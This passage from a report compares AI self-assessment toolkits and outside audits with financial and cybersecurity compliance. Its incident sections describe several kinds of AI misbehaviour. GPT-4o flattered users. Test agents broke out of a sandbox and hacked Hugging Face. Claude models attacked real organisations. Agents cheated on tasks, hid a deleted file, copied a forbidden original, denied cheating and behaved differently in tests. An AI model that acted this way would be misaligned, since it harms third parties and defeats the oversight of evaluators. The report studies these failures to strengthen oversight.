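A toolkit can also mislead people who follow it exactly. Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed 18 AI governance tools, nearly all from governments and international bodies, in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Seven of the tools mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised as unsuitable for the purpose.

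One was the four-fifths rule, which US officials have used since 1978 to look for discrimination in hiring. It compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, and treats a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign. Some software applies the same threshold outside hiring and outside the United States, where it has no legal basis and can hide large differences. If a bank approves 98 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women, the ratio is 82 per cent, so the bank passes even though it rejects women at ten times the rate of men. Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports that US employment officials have warned against using the rule as the only test of fairness.

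The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. Suppose a loan model raises an applicant's score by 20 points when given only their income, by 10 when given only their postcode, and by 40 when given both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its contribution is 25. The postcode's is 15.

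Each of these figures describes one prediction, and critics say they can mislead when people use them to explain a complicated model as a whole. A model's owner can also rig them. To see what happens without an input, the software feeds the model artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, which hid the discrimination from both methods. This is a serious weakness in a self-assessment, because the owner both supplies the model and runs the test.

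The seven tools used the measures in very different ways:

| Tool | Criticised measures | How the tool used them |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's standard terms for buying AI | LIME | Mentioned as an option |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | Explained in a detailed workbook section |
| India's responsible AI paper | SHAP, LIME | Mentioned |
| Singapore's fairness method for finance | Four-fifths rule, SHAP, LIME | Mentioned, with a warning that explanations may introduce bias |
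| AI Verify | SHAP, and a fairness package that draws on the four-fifths rule | Included in the software package |
| GAO's AI accountability framework | The same fairness package | Mentioned as an example |
| OECD's catalogue of tools | All three | 15 entries used or mentioned them |

The figure of seven in 18 therefore overstates how many tools would give users a wrong result. A passing mention may do no harm, and the fairness package also contains other methods. AI Verify's use of SHAP matters more because the software runs the calculation and puts the result in a report.

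### Were the measures corrected?

Toolkit developers have kept the criticised methods, at least in the two best-documented cases. AI Verify Foundation's documentation still lists SHAP as a plugin. By default, the plugin explains the model's behaviour across the whole data set, which is the use critics object to most. The piwheels release listing *aiverify-shap-toolbox* dates a new test version to November 2024, almost a year after the World Privacy Forum's review. Keeping SHAP is defensible, since averages over many predictions can help a developer notice that a model relies heavily on postcodes, but they give an outsider only weak evidence that the model is fair.

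The OECD agreed with the criticism. Karine Perset, who leads its work on AI governance, told Andrews that it could not vet every tool in the catalogue and was working on a way for people to report problems. According to the catalogue's website in 2023, OECD staff vetted submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now carries a disclaimer that the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools. The catalogue still lists SHAP, and OECD's *explainX/explainx* (2026) shows that software found and added a new explanation tool in September. The disclaimer is more honest than the 2023 statement, but it leaves readers to check the tools, and they may have come to the OECD because they couldn't do that themselves.

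### Defence contractors who score their own security

Cybersecurity offers a more direct comparison, because US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must score themselves against 110 security requirements. They start with 110 points and subtract one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so scores range from 110 down to −203. Since late 2020 they have had to file their scores with the Defense Department, whose assessors check some of them.

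The best-documented gap between a self-assessed score and an outside one is at MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor. According to the Justice Department, the company gave itself 104 points in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that its real score was −142 and that it had implemented only 22 per cent of the requirements. The 246-point difference is more than three-quarters of the scale. The company corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

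In another case, the government alleged that Georgia Tech had filed a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The university disputed the case and settled for $875,000 in 2025 without admitting liability. If the allegation was right, checking the sum would not have revealed that the score applied to no real system. Similarly, the answers in a toolkit completed for "our chatbot" might not apply to the version the company sells if that version uses a different model.

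Both organisations were accused of overstating their security, but whistleblowers had brought the cases to the government's attention, so the cases don't show how large the gap typically is. Broader evidence comes from a 2023 report by the Defense Department's Inspector General, which summarised five audits since 2018. The audits found that some contractors had not enforced strong passwords or fixed known vulnerabilities, although their contracts required such protections, and that contracting officials had failed to verify compliance. These findings are consistent with the two lawsuits, but they do not provide an average difference between contractors' scores and the government's.

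### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to publish evidence about their AI. If an employer uses software to screen candidates, an independent auditor must calculate how often the software favours each sex and ethnic group compared with the most favoured group. The employer must then publish a summary and notify candidates. The calculation is the same as in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no pass mark, whether 80 per cent or any other figure.

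The self-assessment comes at an earlier step, when the employer decides whether the law applies. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer can conclude that it is exempt because its recruiters still make the decisions. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit. The researchers' main complaint is that an outsider cannot tell whether the others broke the law, decided that it did not cover them, or used no such software.

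The city's enforcement did not settle the question either. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors tested the city's hotline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring software did not reach the department.

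The auditors' 17 cases were only potential violations, and 32 companies is a small sample. Still, two public bodies examined the same companies and got very different results. A company the department cleared could truthfully tell customers that a regulator had found no problem, much as companies with faulty controls have shown investors a clean auditor's opinion.

### Promises to the White House

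In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their AI for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

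Companies may do more than they disclose, so these scores put an upper limit on how far they fell short. This matters most for the lowest scores, which concern the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's protections could help a thief. But a company can say who checks its security without revealing how that security works, and a score of zero means that outsiders had no evidence beyond the company's promise. Other commitments, such as publishing a model's limitations, are promises to disclose, so a low score on them is much stronger evidence of a broken promise.

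### Gaps that organisations admit

Self-reports are better at revealing what is missing. In Kim and colleagues' first pilot, an interviewee readily said that no central team set standards for documentation. In the second, the future user knew that nobody had provided information about the system's effects. A simple question is enough to reveal that a responsible team or a test is missing, without any measurement.

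Defence contractors also admit to many shortcomings. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors commissioned by the security firm CyberSheath, 87 per cent reported a score below 70, and about four in five said they had no system for finding and managing vulnerabilities. CyberSheath sells help with these problems, so it benefits from alarming figures, but the contractors had little reason to make themselves look worse. The 104 that MORSECORP reported was far above most of these contractors' scores.

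Even MORSECORP had a fault that an honest answer to a basic checklist would have exposed. According to the Justice Department, the company went three years without a consolidated written security plan for its systems. Asking whether the plan existed would have been a simple process check, and an outsider could have verified the answer by requesting a copy.

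## Incidents and behaviour tests of general-purpose models

MORSECORP lacked a document that almost any security checklist would have listed. But the companies behind the best-documented failures of general-purpose AI had policies, ran tests and employed people to review the results. For each of these failures, it is useful to ask which toolkit item should have caught it and whether the company could already have ticked that item.

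Most accounts of these incidents come from the companies themselves, which may leave out embarrassing details. The sample is also biased because companies rarely publish reports about failures that a check prevented. The incidents can therefore show how a careful-looking process fails, but not how often this happens.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to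 restore the previous version, which took about a day.

The sycophancy came from the model's training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

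OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before the full release:

| Review step | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
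| A/B test | A small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, as Goodhart's law predicts.

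The only warning came from some of the expert testers. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good quantitative results, and later described its decision to go with the results as "the wrong call".

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI also had a written policy against it in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject.

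After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems such as hallucination, deception and personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It planned an early trial that users could opt into and promised to publish known limitations with each update.

### Could OpenAI have ticked the boxes?

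AI Verify's edition for generative AI came out the following month, so OpenAI could not have used it, but its items show what a detailed checklist of the time would have caught. The closest item is Safety 4.1.1, which covers benchmarks and red-teaming. OpenAI had test results for the update. The company says it red-teams its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product, so it may not have repeated this for a routine update.

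Whether a "Yes" would have been truthful therefore depends on whether the form covers GPT-4o in general or each version of it. OpenAI released five major updates in the year after GPT-4o's launch, so a form completed once a year would have described a version that most users no longer had.

An item such as "Did you test whether the model flatters users?" would have exposed the gap, but it is easy to write in hindsight. OpenAI's staff knew about the risk and had not added a release test for it. Anyone writing a general toolkit would have needed more foresight than OpenAI's staff had.

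An open-ended question, such as which test results could stop a release, might have worked without that foresight. OpenAI would have had to answer that these were mostly tests for misuse, and that it used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track progress. An outsider could have inferred that a model with a bad personality might be released. In April 2025, this check of OpenAI's process would have been more informative than any of the test scores.

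### Test agents that broke out at OpenAI

More serious failures followed in 2026, when models increasingly worked as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents in one of its tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The test measured how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

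OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which appeared in August, describes several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
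- On 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents had knocked out a server, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a new route. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to stop the test. It linked the alert to the break-in at Hugging Face the next day.

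OpenAI could have given good answers to several toolkit questions beforehand. The Hiroshima questionnaire includes a question about testing in secure environments, and OpenAI had a sandbox. It also had monitoring, which worked on 27 June. According to its report, OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so it could presumably have ticked an item about having one.

The gap was in how to respond to such an alert. OpenAI is now writing rules on which model behaviour requires escalation and who may decide to pause a test. The company expects safety, security and research staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. A toolkit could have exposed the gap by asking who must stop a test and on what evidence. AI Verify's item 10.3.1 on human oversight comes close, because its examples of evidence include rules for escalating high-risk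 cases. But a company could satisfy the item with rules that cover its products but not its tests.

A clearer rule might not have prevented the break-in. The on-call staff investigated the June alert and decided the run could continue, and they might have classed the alert as minor under a written rule too. OpenAI says its new monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had happened.

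OpenAI also had two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess the agents' behaviour. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the decisions of May and June received much less independent scrutiny, and outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own report for those months.

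### An open connection that nobody checked

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's case is the one that a basic process check would most likely have prevented.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines, which belonged to an outside partner's test environment, were online, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies.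 Neither had noticed the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

Before a test starts, someone can spend about a minute trying to open an outside website from the test machine and recording what happens. Anthropic lists carefully checking all routes to the internet among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

Such an item must require the result of an attempted connection. If the question had been "Is the test environment isolated from the internet?", both companies would probably have answered "Yes" in good faith. The item must also specify who makes the attempt, because two companies can each assume that the other has done it.

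The same check would not have caught the problem at OpenAI, because the sandbox had no direct connection and the agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Like the surgical checklist, a connection check is good at catching familiar mistakes.

The three models in Anthropic's incidents also behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The models faced different tasks, and Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents.

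### Different behaviour from the same developer

Standard tests allow a better comparison because every model gets the same tasks. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

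Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs. Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, the highest rate among the 20 models tested. Google had launched 3.8 Flash eleven weeks before Gray Swan's report on Neon. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Doshi and Popa (2026) promoted Flash for "agentic workflows", the kind of work in which Gray Swan found the cheating.

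Anthropic's models also differed in this test, though by less. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent.

Not every test shows such large gaps. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, published the rates at which five models had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tasks. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the figures for each model. The table shows pairs of models from the same developer in the two tests:

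| Developer | What the test counted | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Claude Opus 5, 14.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, 4.1% |
| OpenAI | Cheating on ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% |
| OpenAI | Cheating on cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.4, 14.1% | GPT-5.5, 11.4% |
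| Anthropic | Cheating on cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.7, 9.1% | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, since it is 67 runs against 54 out of 475 each. Gray Swan's results are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, has a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But uncertainty of that size could not explain the gap between Google's two models.

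A checklist about the organisation would probably miss most of this. Google documents its safety work for both generations. For 3.8 Flash, it published a model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, which is a short public description of the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which covers a sister model of Neon, has sections on training, safeguards, monitoring after launch and independent external testing. A checklist could record that such documents exist, or that Google had skipped a step for one model. But if Google took the same steps for both, its answers would be the same, and they could not help a customer choose between a model that cheats in one run in twelve and one that cheats in five runs out of eight.

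A developer's general approach may still affect how its models behave. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so an organisation-level assessment might in principle identify developers whose models do better on average. It would be a rough guide, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

These comparisons assume that the process stayed broadly the same from one model to the next, and it may not have. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) after the summer's incidents. If changes like this explain why one model cheats less than another, process matters a great deal, and the problem with checklists is that they cover it in too little detail.

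OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task works as intended. Two models could therefore go through the same documented steps and behave differently because one was trained on more tasks that rewarded cheating. To detect this difference, a toolkit would need a measurement of how often training rewarded cheating, as well as a record of the steps.

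### What behaviour tests miss

A behaviour test covers only what its designers thought to measure. Gray Swan now has a sycophancy benchmark, on which Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent, but OpenAI had no such test in its release process when it needed one. A good score on one risk is also weak evidence about another. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but cheated more than most OpenAI and Anthropic models. The hospital could not learn from either result whether its chatbot gives the right doses for children.

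Even the right test will usually miss a rare failure, as with the pharmacist's 100 sample answers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in early 2025. If each had one conversation a week, and one conversation in 100,000 contained seriously harmful advice, users would receive such advice 5,000 times a week. A test of 10,000 conversations would probably find none of it.

The result can also depend heavily on how the tester sets up the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs. With a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more when warned. The change in wording alone lowered the rate enough to change a buyer's opinion of a model.

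The software around a model also affects its behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models attacked systems outside the test less than one per cent as often when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. A test of the bare model may therefore overestimate the finished product's danger, and a test of one product may be a poor guide to another company's product that uses the same model.

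Cheating also makes test scores unreliable. In Kouremetis's study, models given no warning passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. NIST had earlier found only a few cases on the same benchmark in which a model looked up the solution online, and Kouremetis puts the cheating rate in that audit at 0.3 per cent of logs. The models in that audit were older, so they may have cheated less, but the two audits may also have differed in what they detected.

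Cheating is hard to detect because testers often rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both can be wrong. AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because it used an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. Asking the models is not a good substitute, since *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models in AISI's study would not admit to cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a more reliable method, planting shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect whether a model takes one. This method catches only the planted shortcuts.

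Results also go out of date. A customer who chose Google's models because of Neon's 8.0 per cent could find that the next release has a much higher or lower rate. The same applies to a model that keeps its name, as GPT-4o did through five major updates. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* similarly criticises one-off evaluations by outsiders for not tracking changes over time. Repeating the same test on every version would solve much of this, provided the developer tells customers when it changes the model.

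Needham and colleagues (2025) showed that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

### Where process evidence reaches further

Testing a model does not reveal who has access to it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model using details from a data breach at another company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment.

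Even if Mythos Preview had passed every test of its behaviour, the group would still have been using it. The relevant evidence is a list of who may use the model, the login records, and proof that somebody compares the two. A plain "Yes" to "Do only authorised people have access?" would not have been enough, because unauthorised people were using genuine credentials.

Keeping records also helps a company find failures that its tests and alarms missed. Anthropic could search 141,006 runs because it had kept the transcripts. It began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the activity, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third. AI Verify's item on keeping logs checks a company's process and does not test the model, but such logs were the main reason anybody learned what the models had done in these incidents.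 Some of the logs had gone unexamined since April, so an outsider should also ask how often somebody reads them.

A test of the model also cannot show what staff will do when an alarm goes off. A company can find out by staging an unannounced alert and recording how long staff take to stop the run. A dated record of such a drill would be better evidence than a copy of the response plan. At OpenAI, a drill before June might have revealed that on-call staff had no clear rule for deciding when to stop a test.

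## How far the accounting comparison carries over to AI

A dated record of an alarm drill is evidence about a safety control, much as an auditor's test of invoice approvals is evidence about a financial one. But most measured evidence on how honestly and accurately organisations report on their controls comes from company accounts, so it applies to AI only as far as the two systems of control resemble each other.

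| Financial reporting | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | Published model report, such as a model card | The developer chooses most of the measurements |
| Financial controls | Safety controls, such as release tests and sandboxes | Nobody can list everything they should prevent |
| Material weakness | None | No agreed size of error that matters |
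| Restatement | Corrected model report or disclosed incident | An incident does not prove that a report was wrong |

Financial statements cover a year that has ended, under accounting rules that companies share. Outsiders also hold much of the evidence. If a company invents a sale, it must also invent a customer, and an auditor can ask the bank whether the money arrived. A model report, by contrast, describes one version of a model around the time of its release, when its most important uses may not have begun. If the hospital's supplier updates its model in March, a January report describes a version that patients no longer use.

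Controls are the closest match. A rule that two people approve each payment and a rule that a pharmacist reads sample AI answers can both fail in design or in operation, and an auditor could test them in much the same way. Deciding which controls should exist is harder for AI. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor starts from the accounts and asks what could make each figure wrong, but an AI auditor has to start from a list of possible harms, which will be incomplete.

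Material weakness has no counterpart in AI because there is no agreed definition of a material error. Financial auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. At a company earning $100 million before tax, a possible error of $5 million would matter and one of $5,000 usually would not. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus even on how large a change in a model's abilities should prompt a new audit. A material weakness could be defined as a failing that might let a model breach its developer's published safety limit before anyone noticed, but this would favour developers who set loose limits or none. It would also probably have excluded OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test, because OpenAI had set no measurable limit on sycophancy.

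An accounting restatement is a useful marker of an earlier failing because it corrects a figure for a known period. An AI incident is a much poorer marker, since a developer who truthfully reports one dangerous answer in 10,000 will still have incidents, and another can report a false score without having any that anybody notices. A corrected test score would be closer to a restatement, but developers often replace a faulty model without revising what they said about it.

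### Which Sarbanes-Oxley findings survive

In AI as in accounting, an admitted fault is more informative than a clean report, because a vendor of any product gains from looking safe and so has little reason to invent a fault. The detection rate of about a third does not carry over, since it depends on what auditors look for and how errors come to light.

Companies that had disclosed a weakness before restating their accounts fared worse than those that had not, apparently because their managers could no longer plead ignorance. This penalty probably carries over to AI too, since a developer that records a danger and releases the model anyway creates the same kind of evidence against itself. Thresholds are also likely to cause similar trouble. Some companies kept their share value just below the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold, and a developer could keep a model just below a legal threshold for computing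 power.

The accounting finding that applies least well to AI is that the most careful studies detected no benefit from attestation. Even the companies exempt from attestation in those studies had an outside auditor examining their accounts. A developer that fills in a toolkit may have no outside check at all, and adding a first check could help far more than adding a second.

This is one reason to think the accounting comparison is too pessimistic about AI. Another is that outsiders can test a model directly, whereas an investor cannot inspect a company's sales ledger. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always get at least black-box access, which lets them put questions of their choice to the system without seeing how it works inside. The answers are evidence about the system itself, and the auditor can repeat the questions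 after every update. A third reason is that there are only a few leading developers, so outsiders could examine each more closely than regulators can examine thousands of companies.

The comparison may be too generous to AI self-assessment. American executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. Their companies use a recognised control framework, an outside firm audits the accounts, and the PCAOB inspects that firm. Even so, most of the companies in the look-back studies gave no warning. An organisation that completes a voluntary toolkit faces almost none of this pressure. Models can also sometimes recognise a behaviour test and behave better during it, whereas a sales ledger doesn't change when an auditor opens it.

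Both cases are partly right, but about different claims. An unchecked toolkit is probably less reliable than the Sarbanes-Oxley experience suggests when it reports that somebody followed a process, such as the pharmacist's review. It is more reliable than that experience suggests when it reports behaviour that an outsider can test again.

### Four levels of outside audit

The value of an outside audit depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) specify that access and what the auditor must still take on trust. The last two columns give their January 2026 estimates, and they call the costs very uncertain.

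| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of querying several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the system's internals, decision records and staff | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
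| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to models, training data and safety communications | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

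At AAL-1, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. At AAL-2, it can also find sloppiness, such as a company publishing only its favourable results. The auditor reads the records of who approved a release. It also compares statistical patterns in the model's output to check that the model on sale is the one it examined. This check addresses the problem of an update in March.

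Neither level is designed to catch a company that hides a whole model. AAL-3 tries to do this partly through compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips all month, for a total of 72 million chip-hours. If its declared training and other work account for 60 million, the auditor can ask what the other 12 million were for. AAL-4 also tries to catch a company that tampers with the records or the chips.

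Brundage and colleagues recommend that all frontier AI get at least an AAL-1 audit and that the leading developers move up to AAL-2 soon. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible when they wrote. Their dates for both levels assume significant investment would begin soon, so the dates are closer to conditional targets than forecasts.

AAL-1 costs about as much as the $433,500 a year that the SEC estimates a company would save by dropping its Sarbanes-Oxley attestation. But a financial audit covers a year, while AAL-1 covers one system and its conclusions go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose matching each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would look at governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident, and monitor the model's everyday behaviour automatically. A certificate would lapse when the facts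 behind it changed. This would deal with the lack of a closed accounting period, if somebody defined which changes are large enough to matter.

### Who would audit the auditors

An AI auditor could be as careless as the financial auditors who tested a review without asking what the reviewer did. Cen and Alur point out that auditors in other fields commonly face audits themselves, from one another or from bodies such as the PCAOB and Britain's Financial Reporting Council. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit organisation to oversee AI auditors. It could punish a bad auditor, for example by revoking its accreditation, and a government would have the final say on the organisation's standards. They also call for tiered accreditation, and for AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of audit quality.

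The PCAOB's record partly supports this idea. Its inspections gave the public a measure of how often audits lacked enough evidence, and no such measure exists for AI audits. Auditors also seem to have done more work because of closer inspection, though researchers found no sign that the accounts improved. An overseer of AI auditors would therefore do well to rerun some of the auditors' tests of AI behaviour as well as read their files.

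Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would forbid fees that depend on the audit's result and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, but they concede that this may not be enough. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay, and they wanted progress on such arrangements by the end of 2026.

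### Tests matched to legal principles

Test suites supply what a checklist lacks in a different way, by linking each principle to a measurement. COMPL-AI, which researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in 2024, does this for the European Union's AI Act. It turns six broad principles into technical requirements and matches these to existing benchmarks. For example, the principle of robustness and safety includes resistance to cyberattacks, and one test of this is whether a user can trick a model into abandoning its instructions. Each model gets scores between 0 and 1. The first round covered 12 language models and exposed shortcomings in both the models and the benchmarks.

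COMPL-AI gives outsiders a result, whereas a tick in AI Verify may not. A COMPL-AI score of 0.87 summarises a model's performance on questions that researchers chose to represent a legal text. It does not mean that the model complies with 87 per cent of the law or behaves lawfully 87 per cent of the time, and the Act sets no passing score for those questions. Averages can also hide a serious fault. A model that scores 0.95 on five requirements and 0.45 on resistance to attack averages about 0.87, the same as a model that scores 0.87 on all six. A hospital whose chatbot is open to the public should much prefer the second model.

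Even with a legal limit, somebody would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the law allowed at most one dangerous answer in 1,000, and the tester accepted a 5 per cent risk of wrongly overturning the presumption. The result would depend on which presumption the law chose:

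- If the law presumes that the chatbot complies, the tester has to prove a breach. In a sample of 1,000 answers, that takes four dangerous ones. A chatbot that gives three dangerous answers passes, although that is three times the limit.
- If the law presumes that the chatbot does not comply, the hospital has to prove that it does. It needs about 3,000 answers without a single dangerous one. A perfect result on 1,000 answers is too little evidence.

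Black-box tests also have limits, as Cen and Alur acknowledge. These tests cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, so an auditor sometimes needs documents or deeper access as well.

### What the law requires

Laws now require some of the largest developers to report on themselves, mostly about extreme risks. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

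According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the large developers must publish a yearly framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks and how their practices fit standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, every frontier developer must also publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and risk assessments, and say whether outside evaluators took part. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the framework must cover risks from models a company uses only internally, and that companies may redact trade secrets and security details.

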